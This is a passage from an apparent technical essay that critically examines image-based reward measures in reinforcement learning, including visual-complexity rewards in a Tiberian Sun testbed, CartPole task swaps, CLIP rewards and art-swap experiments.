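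One simple filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, turning a four-by-four tile into a map of 12 differences. The flat tile gives twelve zeros and an entropy of 0. The half-and-half tile gives four ones and eight zeros, or 0.92 bits, and the checkerboard gives six of +1 and six of −1, or 1 bit. The filter therefore separates the half-and-half tile from the checkerboard, which the earlier measures scored alike. It also separates the 16 ordered shades from the scrambled ones. When each ordered shade is one step lighter than the last, every difference is 1 and the entropy is 0. A scrambled tile can produce twelve different values, or 3.58 bits, so noise again scores highest.

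Trained filters may respond less to noise than this one. Smirnov, Kononov and colleagues (2026), in *ERank in Latent Space as an Image-Complexity and Richness Measure*, studied a related score that uses entropy to count how many independent directions a picture activates in a network's feature maps. They proved that adding random noise to the maps pushes the score towards its maximum. But when they added noise to the pixels of 1,000 pictures, the scores mostly fell relative to those of the clean pictures. In one network, the noisy pictures dropped by an average of 127 to 158 places in the ranking, depending on the layer. In another, they rose by 45 places at an early layer and fell at the two later ones. The trained encoder seems to remove much of the noise before it reaches the maps.

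The 2022 encoder might do the same, because it was trained on pictures of bases, not static. Its training did penalise inaccurate reconstructions of its input images, which could have made its filters less responsive to noise. Scoring a frame of random pixels would test this, but Buckley and colleagues do not report doing so.

### A reward that drifts

The running minimum, C_min, makes the reward drift during training. Suppose C_max is 100, the lowest score so far is 40, and a half-built base scores 70. Its reward is (70 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 0.5. The agent then loses everything, leaving an image of bare ground that scores 10. The next time the half-built base appears, its reward is (70 − 10) / (100 − 10) = 0.67, although neither the picture nor the game has changed.

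The drift always raises rewards and narrows the gaps between them, but it keeps the pictures in the same order. A smaller base that scores 55 earns 0.25 before the defeat and 0.5 after it, so the larger base's advantage shrinks from 0.25 to 0.17. In the 2022 testbed, the drift was probably brief because an untrained agent loses battles early and soon sees nearly empty terrain. In a commercial game, one black loading screen late in training could change the reward for every later frame.

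If H is Shannon entropy, a picture of a base is also unlikely to reach the top of the scale, because a feature map has maximum entropy only when its values are spread evenly over all the bins. If real screens score between 40 and 50 on a scale that runs to 100, the highest reward is only 0.17.

### Agreement with human ratings

Buckley and colleagues did not compare their scores with human judgements of complexity, but other researchers have done so for similar measures. Smirnov and colleagues' score correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of 9,600 images. A simpler score, the average strength of a network's activations, reached 0.53 with Smirnov and colleagues' network and 0.68 with the one its inventors had used. In *CLIC*, Liu, Zhao and Chen (2024) instead compared four measures with the output of a network trained on human ratings. On 1,000 photographs, the correlations were 0.56 for activation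 strength, 0.53 for Shannon entropy, 0.50 for edge density and, in absolute value, 0.38 for file compression.

These figures show moderate to good agreement, mostly on photographs. Results are less consistent for drawn graphics, which are closer to a sprite-based game. Ellemose and Elmqvist (2025), in *Eye of the Beholder*, asked 318 people to rate 640 charts and found no correlation between the ratings and standard image measures such as entropy, though a vision-language model's ratings agreed well with the human ones. Chu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Visualization Image Complex?*, collected ratings of 1,800 visualisations from 349 people and found image measures that did correlate with them, chiefly the number of corners and the number of distinct colours. The studies may not conflict, because these two measures count corners and colours that people can name, rather than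 calculating entropy.

Colour counts also help predict human ratings of complexity in art. In *Complexity in Complexity*, Sarıtaş, Dayan and colleagues (2025) started with a model based on the number of segments and kinds of object in an image. Adding the number of unique colours, a measure closely related to visual entropy, raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.73 to 0.81 for one set of artworks and from 0.89 to 0.94 for a set of abstract Suprematist paintings. By contrast, Smirnov and colleagues' network score had almost no correlation with colourfulness (0.03), but correlated at about 0.5 with each of edge density, sharpness and compressed file size.

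The unit confound can affect a complexity score through edges and colours, and the progress confound can affect it through the number of objects. Both confounds would still affect a score that matched human ratings perfectly.

### Ownership, strength and position

The formula has no term for who owns a building, how strong a unit is or whether it stands in a useful place. If an enemy captures the agent's barracks and the renderer changes its trim from blue to red, the score may hardly change. A tank guarding a bridge and an identical tank stuck behind a hill add about the same amount to the score. A building close to collapse may score higher than an intact one if the artist drew smoke and flames over it.

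The 2022 testbed avoids most of these cases because everything built on captured ground belongs to the agent. In a full strategy game, the enemy's base would be on screen too, and destroying it would lower the reward.

Buckley and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They expect the complexity of a still image to track success in base-building and city-building games but in few other settings, because most reinforcement learning tasks involve movement. They plan to add a measure of complex behaviour over time. Unless that measure also accounted for who owns the units, a moving enemy army would give the agent as much reward as its own.

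## Experiments that replace the task and keep the artwork

Buckley and colleagues tested both of their measures as rewards in their own small base-building game. They worried that the game's stronger units might also have more complex sprites, so they repeated the experiment with the pole-balancing task CartPole, rather than the game's battles, controlling the pictures.

### The Tiberian Sun Grid World

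The testbed takes its sprites and unit statistics from *Command & Conquer: Tiberian Sun*, a strategy game that the researchers describe as similar to *StarCraft II* but visually simpler. It leaves out most of the original game, and the agent doesn't place buildings or move troops. The agent faces one randomly picked enemy unit and chooses a unit of its own to fight it.

A program called the Battle Simulator decides who wins. It uses each unit's cost, health, armour type, weapon damage and reload delay, which come from an open-source version of the game. For the agent's unit a and the enemy unit b, it calculates

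time for a to destroy b = (health of b ÷ (damage per shot of a × armour modifier)) × reload delay of a

cost-effectiveness of a = cost of b ÷ time for a to destroy b

It then repeats this with the units' roles swapped, and the unit with the higher cost-effectiveness wins. The same two units always produce the same result.

A unit can have a higher cost-effectiveness than an opponent that would destroy it first in a real exchange of fire. Suppose a tank costs 800 and has 400 health, while a rifle squad costs 100 and has 100 health. The tank does 40 damage per shot, halved against infantry, and reloads in 50 units of time. It needs 5 shots, or 250 units of time, to destroy the squad, so its cost-effectiveness is the squad's cost divided by that time, or 100 ÷ 250 = 0.4. The squad does 10 damage per shot, halved against armour, and reloads in 20 units of time. It needs 80 shots, or 1,600 units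 of time, to destroy the tank, so its cost-effectiveness is 800 ÷ 1,600 = 0.5, which is higher than the tank's.

Rearranging the formula shows that the winner is the unit with the higher value of

health × damage per unit of time ÷ cost

A high price therefore puts a unit at a disadvantage. The artists may well have given the most elaborate sprites to the most expensive units. If so, those sprites could belong to units that often lose in this simulator, and the unit confound could have hurt the image reward instead of helping it.

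The testbed's renderer, called the Image Generator, places sprites of units and structures on bare terrain divided into plots. Each victory fills the next plot with units or structures, and each defeat empties the most recently filled plot. The plots fill from left to right, then top to bottom. The number of filled plots therefore equals victories minus defeats, as long as there is a filled plot to empty after each defeat.

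### Four rewards for the same battles

The researchers compared four rewards:

- a survival signal, paid only at the end of the episode
- the survival signal plus +1 for each battle won and −1 for each battle lost
- the survival signal plus the visual complexity of the picture after each battle
- the survival signal plus the visual entropy of that picture, meaning its number of distinct pixel values

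Buckley and colleagues call the +1/−1 reward a perfect potential function. It equals the change in the number of filled plots, whereas the two visual rewards depend on the current picture rather than on how much it has changed. This difference matters less in this game than it might, because the land an agent holds doesn't affect its next fight. A win improves the current picture and every later one, so the agent's best choice is nearly always to try to win the current battle.

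The exception is the final victory. Like the agent that finishes its base and never attacks, an agent might gain by delaying victory if the survival reward were small enough, but the paper does not give the size of that reward.

The agent was an advantage actor-critic (A2C). Its actor chooses actions, and its critic estimates the expected return from each state. Training makes an action more likely if it turns out better than the critic estimated. The agent also made some choices at random, less often as training went on, so that it would try different units.

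An episode required 10, 20 or 40 battles, and the environment reset if the agent took too many steps to finish. At intervals, the researchers tested the agent in a separate environment and recorded the proportion of battles it won. This was a sound check because it measured success by the simulator's rules rather than by the image reward. They smoothed the results over the last 15 tests and averaged them over 250 training sessions for each reward.

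Agents trained on visual complexity learned about as fast as those trained on the +1/−1 reward. Both groups learned faster than agents with the survival signal alone, and their lead grew as episodes became longer. Agents trained on visual entropy did less well. At 40 battles per episode, they learned clearly faster than agents with the survival signal alone but clearly slower than those trained on visual complexity. The paper presents these results as averaged learning curves, without a table of win rates.

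The lag may occur because visual entropy stops rising once every colour has appeared. The fifth plot may well add new colours, but the thirty-fifth probably adds none, and from then on the reward is the same after a win as after a loss. Buckley and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, which they could have checked by plotting the count against the number of filled plots.

The network-based measure of visual complexity thus outperformed a crude measure in long episodes. The number of pixels that differ from bare terrain would have been a stronger baseline. It rises with every filled plot and needs no neural network, so it might have performed as well as visual complexity with much less effort.

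### The same pictures driven by CartPole

In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right at each step to keep a pole upright. According to the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page, which documents the current version, every step earns +1, including the step on which the agent fails. The episode ends when the pole tips more than 12 degrees or the cart leaves its track. Buckley and colleagues used the CartPole-v0 variant, which limits episodes to 200 steps.

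The researchers converted CartPole's numeric reward into progress across the terrain. While the agent kept the pole up, it advanced and the renderer filled more plots with *Tiberian Sun* units and structures. The visual measures scored those pictures as before. For the survival signal, they withheld the accumulated reward until the end of the episode. They tested episodes of 50, 100 and 200 steps, again averaging results over 250 training sessions.

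Visual complexity again performed about as well as the +1 reward, and it outperformed the survival signal by more than it had in the battles. Surprisingly, visual entropy outperformed both visual complexity and the +1 reward, and its lead over visual complexity grew with episode length.

Buckley and colleagues conclude that the underlying task "appears to make no difference" to visual complexity. This is to be expected, because in both experiments the renderer turned a record of successes into developed land, and the measure was never applied to images of a battle or a pole. CartPole's ordinary display would have been a harder test, since it shows one cart and one pole whether the agent is in control or about to fail.

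The researchers themselves expect their reward to work mainly in games where assets pile up. The swap had turned CartPole into one.

### How sprites could have affected the battles

A push to the left has no sprite, so replacing the task gives good evidence that the reward can work without the unit confound.

Whether the battles had a unit confound is less clear. A sprite can affect the image reward only if it appears in the scored picture. If each captured plot showed the unit that won it, units with more detailed sprites would have earned more reward, as in the two-unit game. But the predefined expansion may have fixed what appeared on each plot as well as the order of expansion. In that case, the picture would have been the same whether the tank or the rifle squad won, and the sprites could not have influenced the agent's choice between them.

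The paper's description allows both readings. Under the second, the swap protected the study from a confound that its renderer had already excluded.

Buckley and colleagues could have measured the suspected correlation between unit strength and sprite complexity without training any agents. The Battle Simulator's formula gives the result of every possible pairing, so they could have calculated each unit's share of wins. They could then have used the complexity measure to score each sprite alone on bare ground and compared the two lists. The paper does not report this comparison, or results with shuffled sprites or visually busy pictures of defeat. The researchers do not appear to have published a follow-up.

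### Why CartPole is an easy test for a positive reward

The swap to CartPole left the progress confound in place and also made the test easier. A CartPole episode ends when the pole falls, whereas the battle game continues after the agent loses a battle and a plot with it. Because the agent receives no further reward once the episode ends, any reward that stays positive encourages it to keep the pole up, whatever the picture shows.

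Take a ten-step version in which each step with the pole upright fills one plot. One measure pays 1 point per filled plot. Another pays a constant 1 point per step. A perverse measure pays 11 minus the number of filled plots, so it scores a developed base below bare ground. Suppose that one agent drops the pole after the second step while another keeps it up for all ten:

| Measure | Pole falls after step 2, episode ends | Pole falls after step 2, episode runs on to step 10 | Pole up for all 10 steps |
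|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with filled plots | 3 | 19 | 55 |
| Constant | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Falls with filled plots | 19 | 91 | 55 |

Under the ordinary rules, the episode ends when the pole falls, and all three measures give more total reward for ten steps than for two. An agent could therefore learn to balance the pole even from the measure that scores buildings as bad. If the episode instead continues after the fall with the picture frozen, only the rising measure gives more reward for balancing. The constant measure gives the same reward either way, and the perverse one gives more for dropping the pole.

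The documentation of imitation, an open-source library for learning rewards and behaviour from people, warns generally about such tasks. It notes that reward learning in CartPole can be solved by learning "a single bit: the sign of the reward". It recommends episodes of fixed length, and by default several of the library's methods cannot be trained without them. It also cites an experiment in which the imitation method GAIL reached a third of expert performance without ever seeing the expert.

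A fixed-length version would have made the 2022 swap a harder test, but it would not have removed the progress confound. The rising measure passes in the last two columns of the table because the renderer draws more buildings when the agent succeeds.

A paired task can also expose this weakness. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave et al., 2020) includes two small environments in which the agent can either keep moving between two states until time runs out or enter a third state and end the episode. Each step earns +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should keep moving, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should end the episode immediately.

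Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert in EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random in EarlyTerm−. Another succeeded only in EarlyTerm−. A researcher who tested in only one environment could have concluded that an implementation was able to learn when it just had a built-in bias toward long or short episodes.

The bias can come from the sign of the reward. In GAIL, a network estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) points out that the reward −log(1 − D) works well in tasks that call for a survival bonus. Since D lies between 0 and 1, this reward is never negative. The alternative, log D, is never positive, so it cannot reward an agent for staying alive.

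The 2022 visual rewards are never negative either. MountainCar, another standard task, would have been useful to test alongside CartPole because its episode ends in success, when the car reaches the top of a hill. Suppose the map starts with ten filled plots and the renderer clears one for every step the car takes. An agent rewarded for the number of plots left would earn 9 + 8 = 17 by finishing in two steps, but 9 + 8 + … + 0 = 45 by taking ten. It would learn to delay, even though the picture correctly gets worse with each step.

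### Did noise help visual entropy?

Buckley and colleagues argue that visual entropy must have improved exploration in CartPole, because it beat even the +1 reward. They suggest that noise in the count may have led the agent to try more actions, which would help in a simple task but not in the battles. They did not test this, and they call for experiments in other testbeds before drawing a firm conclusion.

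The count might not have been noisy, because the same picture always has the same number of distinct pixel values. If the contents of each plot were fixed in advance, the agent would have received the same sequence of rewards in every episode until the pole fell. The rewards would have varied between episodes only if the renderer chose the contents at random.

The rules of CartPole explain part of the result, even without noise. When the count stops rising, it becomes a constant positive reward, which is what CartPole normally gives. A constant reward would prevent an agent in the battles from telling wins from losses, but it would not harm an agent balancing a pole. Visual entropy could therefore lag in the battles and still do well in CartPole.

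This explains why visual entropy matched the +1 reward but not why it did better, which might be due to the size of the rewards. Visual complexity lies between 0 and 1, while a raw count of pixel values could be in the hundreds, and the paper mentions no rescaling. Unless the training code compensates, larger rewards mean larger updates to the actor and critic, which can speed up learning or disrupt it.

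*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) provides a ready-made way to separate the two explanations. It repeats CartPole with random noise added to the reward at five levels, with standard deviations from 0.1 to 10, and separately with the reward multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 100. Osband and colleagues designed these versions to test whether agents can cope with noise and unusual reward scales. Making the same changes to the +1 reward in the 2022 setup would show whether either one could reproduce visual entropy's lead.

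### Testbeds in which looks do not predict value

Other testbeds separate the picture from the task more thoroughly, although their designers built them to study agents rather than image-based rewards. In one task from the suite by Osband and colleagues, the agent sees a handwritten digit and earns +1 for naming it correctly and −1 for a mistake. The task is a contextual bandit, so the agent's answer does not influence which picture comes next.

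The equivalent experiment in the *Tiberian Sun* testbed would fill a random number of plots after each battle, whoever won, so a visual reward would contain no information about the result. If agents still learned faster than with the survival signal alone, the cause would have to be noise or some other side effect of the extra reward. This would have directly tested the exploration explanation.

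*MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) generates small games with random rules and rewards, and represents each state as a regular polygon. The experiments used eight states. *MDP Playground* can also shift, rotate, flip or resize the polygons without changing the game, and agents learned more slowly as more of these changes were combined.

A reward for polygons with many corners would help in some of these games by luck and mislead the agent in others. Running it across many random games would show how often a measure unrelated to the task succeeds by chance. These runs need little compute, since training a simple agent for 20,000 steps takes about 35 seconds on one laptop core without pictures, and a few times longer with them.

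*Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) is a 3D game in which the link between looks and value changes from one episode to the next, while the objects stay recognisable. The player uses potions to turn stones into more valuable ones and drops them into a cauldron for points. The stones differ in size, colour and shape, and within an episode, stones that look the same are worth the same. The effects of the potions also change between episodes. There are 167,424 possible combinations of these rules.

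A large purple stone may therefore be worth 15 points in one episode and −3 in another, so a reward could not rely on a lasting coincidence between a stone's size or colour and its value. But each stone also has a marker whose brightness shows its current value in the same way in every episode. A reward based on the marker would keep working even if it captured nothing about the potions, just as visual complexity could track filled plots without capturing anything about the battles.

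Changing the link so often also makes the game hard for agents to learn. Even with the game's own points as the reward, the two agents that Wang and colleagues tested averaged only 140 and 156 points per episode. A player that used potions at random until a stone reached its top value averaged 146, and one that reasoned optimally within each trial averaged 284. If an agent trained on an image reward failed at this game, a researcher would need a run with the true reward to find out whether the image reward caused the failure.

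### The same pictures under different rules

A task swap can break the progress confound if it changes which pictures count as success. *HackAtari* (2024), a collection of altered Atari games, edits a game's memory or rewards while the game runs. Some of the reward changes give a game a new goal, such as playing peacefully in a shooting game. Explosions still look the same, but they now indicate bad play, so a reward for busy pictures that worked in the original game would push the agent towards the wrong behaviour.

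So far, researchers have used these variations to look for shortcuts in what agents learn from the true score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from *Pong*. The computer's paddle normally follows the ball up and down, so an agent can learn to watch that paddle instead of the ball. In one variation, the computer's paddle stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. The sprites are the same and returning the ball is no harder, but the agent can no longer use the computer's paddle as a cue.

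Across 15 altered games, most people played as well as before or better, while every type of deep-learning agent did much worse in most of them. IMPALA, the most robust type, lost more than half its score in 10 of the games. Some of the alterations changed colours instead of play, so these totals do not isolate the effect of changing the task. They do show that an agent can earn a high true return in one version of a game while depending on an incidental cue. A reward that has passed its tests in only one version could also depend on such a cue.

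Alam (2026), in *Beyond Perception Errors*, showed 14 vision-language models pictures of finished board games and asked them to name the winner or the loser. Each model judged the same boards under the usual rule and under a reversed one. In Reversi, for example, the player with more pieces normally wins, but under the reversed rule the player with fewer pieces wins. There were no draws, so guessing would be right half the time.

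The models answered correctly 67.1 per cent of the time under the usual rules and 52.5 per cent under the reversed ones. In Reversi the figures were 71.9 and 51.8 per cent, and in Dots and Boxes, where players compete to claim squares, they were 73.8 and 50.0 per cent. In both games, as in the Grid World, having more on the board normally means winning. Alam did not train agents on the answers, but a scorer that still applied the usual rule would reward an agent in reversed Reversi for collecting pieces, even though the player with more pieces loses.

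The wording of the question mattered more than the artwork. When Alam replaced "winner" and "loser" with made-up words, accuracy under the reversed rules rose to 63.1 per cent, close to the 65.4 per cent under the usual ones. Replacing the game pieces with letters raised it only to 54.9 per cent. The models could therefore often see who had more pieces, but had trouble treating that player as the loser. Asking them to reason step by step raised accuracy to 85.0 per cent under the usual rules, but only to 74.1 per cent under the reversed ones.

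## Experiments that keep the task and change the artwork

An art swap, the opposite of a task swap, changes the renderer while keeping the rules and the true reward fixed. If a score that helped the agent before the swap no longer does, the artwork is the likely cause. The experimenter should change only the images sent to the scorer. If an agent that plays from the screen also sees the new art, it may play worse for that reason, and the drop could be mistaken for a fault in the score.

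### A sprite swap in the scorer's frames only

In *VLM-Guided Experience Replay*, Sharony, Jurgenson and colleagues (2026) changed the artwork of DoorKey, a game from the MiniGrid collection of small grid worlds, and kept the task the same. The agent has to pick up a key, open a locked door and walk to a goal square, and it earns no reward until it gets there. Its input is a table of numbers giving the object, colour and state of every square, with no picture.

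The agent learns from a replay buffer, a store of past steps that it samples repeatedly to update its estimates. Ordinary prioritised replay favours steps where the agent's prediction was badly wrong. If Q(s, a) is the estimated return from taking action a in state s, the error is

δ = Q(s, a) − (r + γQ(s′, a′))

where r is the reward that followed and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. Early in training, before the agent has ever reached the goal, these errors are mostly noise. The researchers therefore multiplied them by a score from a small vision-language model, Perception-LM, which has one billion parameters. The model receives a clip of 32 frames and a question asking whether the clip clearly shows a success. The question names neither the goal nor any object. A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, so

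priority = score × |δ|

By the middle of training, half of each batch comes from this priority ranking and the other half comes from the buffer at random.

For the swap, the researchers redrew only the frames sent to the model. In the misleading version, objects had the wrong sprites, so a key might look like lava and a door like a box. In the abstract version, high-contrast noise patterns replaced the sprites. The rules, the true reward and the agent's table of numbers did not change.

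With the normal art, agents learned fastest and almost always succeeded by the end. Both altered versions slowed learning, lowered the final success rate and made results vary more between runs. With the abstract art, the model's scores gave no advantage over ordinary prioritised replay. The paper generally uses five random seeds per setting. It plots these results without printing the values, and does not name the grid size or the learning algorithm.

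Those details affect how much performance the agents could lose. In the paper's main results, every method solved the smallest grid, which was 8 by 8 squares. On the largest, 16 by 16, the model's scores raised the best success rate from 80 to 100 per cent with the DQN learning algorithm and from 16 to 84 per cent with the IQN algorithm.

### Why the advantage disappeared

The priority formula suggests why performance settled at that level. If the noise patterns led the model to answer yes to every clip, each priority would equal |δ|, and the method would become roughly ordinary prioritised replay. Answers unrelated to the content would have a similar effect on a random part of the buffer. If the model answered no to every clip, all priorities would be equal and the agent would sample the whole buffer uniformly. Uniform sampling did much worse in the main results, reaching only 24 per cent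 on the largest grid. It therefore seems more likely that performance dropped because the scores no longer carried information than because the model answered no to every clip.

Sharony and colleagues conclude that the method depends on the model recognising objects such as keys and doors. The model's mistakes with the normal art support this conclusion. In a set of 2,000 clips, it wrongly reported 185 successes, and 137 of those clips showed the agent picking up the key or opening the door. The abstract art did not lack contrast, so a lack of visual detail is unlikely to explain the drop.

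The new art may instead have moved the model's scores across a cutoff. The model outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the main experiments count anything above 0.5 as a yes. When the researchers reworded the question, one version put every clip above the cutoff and another put every clip below it. In both cases, a randomly chosen success still scored higher than a randomly chosen failure at least 95 per cent of the time. New sprites could shift the scores in the same way without stopping the model from telling successes from failures. Comparing the raw scores for normal and altered frames would separate the two explanations, but the paper does not report it.

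In either case, the art probably changed a large share of the answers. In a separate test on the largest grid, the researchers moved the yes label from some clips to others at random. Agents still succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time when up to a quarter of the labels were moved. Success fell to 40 per cent when half were moved and 44 per cent when three-quarters were.

### Replay priority is not reward

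The model's score in this experiment only affects how often the agent learns from a past step, while the game's own reward still defines success. Even a step with a score of 0 keeps at least half its usual chance of selection. In a robot-arm task where the researchers counted the selections, steps from yes clips were selected 1.41 times as often as under random sampling, and steps from no clips 0.91 times as often. Misleading art can therefore waste training time, as a poor potential does, but it doesn't change which policy is best.

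The same sprites could do more harm through a reward than they did through replay, because a reward offers no such protection. Suppose the model gave lower scores to clips in which the agent touches something that looks like lava. If those scores were the reward, an agent might get more reward by leaving the disguised key on the floor, and it would never open the door.

The result does not show that the original scores were faulty. DoorKey's key is meant to look like a key, so a scorer that relies on its appearance uses a deliberate signal, like the outlines in *Team Fortress 2*.

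### The CLIP reward

Three years earlier, Rocamonde and colleagues had changed a game's artwork while using a model's score as the reward itself. Their scorer was CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. As in other text-goal rewards, the agent earns more when the list of numbers for the picture, v, is close to the list for the goal sentence, t. The measure of closeness is their cosine similarity:

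reward = (t · v) / (‖t‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers equals 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. For MountainCar, the sentence was "a car at the peak of the mountain, next to the yellow flag".

A frame contains much that has nothing to do with the goal, and all of it can affect v. The researchers therefore added an optional correction called goal-baseline regularisation. It uses a second sentence that describes the scene without the goal, here "a car in the mountain", with its own list b. After scaling all three lists to length 1, the reward becomes

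reward = 1 − ½ ‖α·proj(v) + (1 − α)·v − t‖²

where proj(v) is the point closest to v on the straight line through b and t. When α is 0, this is the ordinary cosine similarity. When α is 1, only the position along the line counts, and the reward ignores every other difference between frames.

An example with lists of three numbers shows the effect. Let the goal sentence be t = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the baseline be b = (0.8, −0.6, 0). They differ only in the second number, which represents the car's height. The third number represents the amount of empty sky in view. A frame with the car near the top and a lot of sky is v = (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). A frame with the car lower down and no sky is v = (0.96, 0.28, 0).

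| Frame | Reward with α = 0 | Reward with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Car near the top, much sky | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Car lower down, no sky | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The plain reward favours the lower car because of the sky, and the correction reverses the order. But the correction can remove only features that do not help to distinguish the two sentences. If CLIP associated peaks with snow, for instance, snow would lie partly along the line from b to t, and white paint in the valley could still earn reward. The researchers also worried that the line might miss something relevant to the goal, so they tuned α. Most values between 0 and 1 worked better than either extreme.

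### MountainCar with and without textures

The standard version of MountainCar is a bare line drawing. The car is too weak to drive straight up the hill, so it has to roll back and forth to build up speed. Rocamonde and colleagues plotted the CLIP reward against the car's position and found that it peaked roughly where it should, at the top of the hill. The rest of the curve was so irregular that they expected an agent to have trouble learning from it.

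The researchers then drew textures on the mountain and the car. With textures and regularisation together, the reward curve followed the slope of the hill. For most values of α, agents trained on the textured version reached the flag in every test. With the default drawing, the researchers could not train a successful agent.

The reward is a likely cause of the difference, because the textures probably affected the agent only through it. The agent's policy was a small network with two layers of 64 units each, a design suited to reading the car's position and speed rather than a picture. The researchers also kept episodes from ending early, which avoids the weakness of the 2022 CartPole swap.

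A second test used a simulated humanoid robot that had to learn to kneel. With the simulator's original colours, it succeeded in 36 per cent of trials. More realistic colours for the robot and its background raised this to 91 per cent, and a better camera angle raised it to 100 per cent. The simulator has no score for kneeling, so one of the researchers watched 100 recordings of each trained agent and counted a success when the robot knelt for at least half the time. Judging by eye can introduce bias, but bias alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 55 percentage points.

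### Realism and stylised games

Rocamonde and colleagues suggest that CLIP works better on realistic pictures because they are closer to its training images. This fits both results, but the researchers chose the textures to make the scene look more like "a car at the peak of a mountain", so the new art also matched the wording of the goal more closely. The textures may also have given CLIP more visual detail to distinguish positions.

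To separate these explanations, an experiment could compare a cartoon mountain with a snowy top, which matches the words, with a photographic brick texture, which is more realistic but does not match them. If only the cartoon worked, recognisable content would matter more than realism.

Whether CLIP needs realism or only recognisable content matters for games with stylised art. If it needs only recognisable content, a well-drawn cartoon tank might be enough. If it needs realism, a strategy game with tiny sprites seen from above may produce a reward too irregular to learn from, even if players can recognise the sprites easily. If the art lacks whichever one CLIP needs, the problem would be fairly easy to notice, because the agent would not learn.

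A game that mixes art styles could cause a less obvious failure. Suppose its militia look like soldiers in a photograph, while its strongest unit is an abstract glowing shape. A reward for resembling "a powerful army" might rise with each new militia but barely change with each new shape. The agent would fill its army with militia, much like the agent that chose the ornate walker in the two-unit game.

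Larger models may be less sensitive to style. The researchers tried four CLIP models on the kneeling task, and the robot learned to kneel only with the largest. The other three had a success rate of zero. But the researchers did not repeat the texture comparison across model sizes, so it is unclear whether larger models depend less on the artwork or only give better rewards once the artwork is suitable.

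### The modified-game method

The method of redrawing a game while keeping its rules comes from research on people. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* used a platform game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and enemies. The researchers redrew it in several versions with the same layout, rules and shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version, told only to use the arrow keys and finish as quickly as possible.

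| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original art | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading sprites | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Real objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| All of these cues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

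In the misleading version, enemies were drawn as coins, spikes as ice cream, and the key and door as hazards. Players took longer with this version than with plain blocks, so false cues were worse than no cues. The art also affected the order in which they explored. Nearly everyone went to the key before the door in the original game, compared with 42 of 120 players when both were plain blocks.

Another small game in the study shows how familiar art can mislead. It contains a robot, a princess and several invisible rewards in the empty space around them. The 30 human players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did. A scorer that rewarded reaching the princess would train an agent to end the game early, and the agent's clips would look like successes to anyone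 who checked them.

### Visual complexity as a confound in the method

The researchers acknowledged a flaw in their design, since hiding an object's meaning usually also changes how complex the screen looks. Players might have been slower because the altered versions were more visually complex, regardless of any cues they had lost.

To test this, the researchers trained an agent on similar versions of a smaller game. The agent starts without any knowledge of keys or ladders, so removing their meaning should not affect it, but extra visual complexity might. The agent took about as long as in the original game when the researchers hid the objects' meanings, disguised the objects or textured the empty space, but it needed nearly twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers attribute the slowdown to the type of network, which applies the same filters across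 the whole picture and so works best when similar objects look alike.

This control is helpful but limited. Each average covers five training runs that solved the game and excludes any that failed. With so few runs, a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed. An agent may also respond to a busy screen differently than a person would.

Art swaps for image-based rewards raise the same concern. Replacing every object with noise changes both what the picture means and how detailed it is. Exchanging sprites between objects mostly changes the meaning, because the same sprites stay in use. Of the two altered versions that Sharony and colleagues tried, the misleading one, which exchanges sprites, is therefore the cleaner test of whether a scorer depends on recognising objects.

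For the 2022 measure of visual complexity, detail is the suspected cause rather than a nuisance. An experimenter could swap the sprites of the strongest and weakest units in the *Tiberian Sun* testbed, but only in the frames that the measure scores. The game's set of sprites and the agent's own view would stay the same, so if the winning units' sprites appear in the scored frames, any change in the agent's choice of units would come from the reward. A second swap could replace each sprite with an equally detailed one of something unrelated, such as furniture. The complexity reward should barely change, while a reward that depends on recognising tanks should fail.

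### Altering the picture that the agent receives

Other experiments change the agent's view of the game instead of the scorer's. If gₐ is the renderer for the agent and gₛ the renderer for the scorer, the agent chooses its action from gₐ(s) and receives the reward f(gₛ(s)). Changing gₛ changes the reward but not what the agent sees. Changing gₐ after training can change the agent's behaviour, but the experimenter learns nothing about f from it.

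In *KAGE-Bench*, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) tested agents in this second way. Their platform game calculates its reward from the player's position, with small penalties for jumping, standing still and taking time, so the artwork cannot affect the reward. They trained agents that play from the screen under one visual setting and tested them under another. The two settings in each of the 34 pairs differed in a single visual parameter, and they trained ten agents per pair.

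Colour and image filters reduced average success the most, from 83 to 11 per cent. New backgrounds reduced it from 90 to 42 per cent, and a new look for the player's character reduced it from 76 to 60 per cent. These figures use the best result each agent reached at any point in training, so an agent taken from the end of training might do worse. With the filters on, agents covered 78 per cent of the course on average, compared with 88 per cent without them, but they rarely finished it.

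*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* reports similar failures in Atari games when only colours change. In *Boxing*, agents trained with the PPO algorithm typically scored 99 points, but only −1 when the researchers coloured the player's boxer red. In *Breakout*, the typical score fell from 391 to 4 when the paddle and ball were red, but was 413 when all the blocks were red. People played about as well as before with the red boxer or the red paddle and ball. PPO agents also kept their scores in both games when they received simple masks marking each object's position instead of the full picture.

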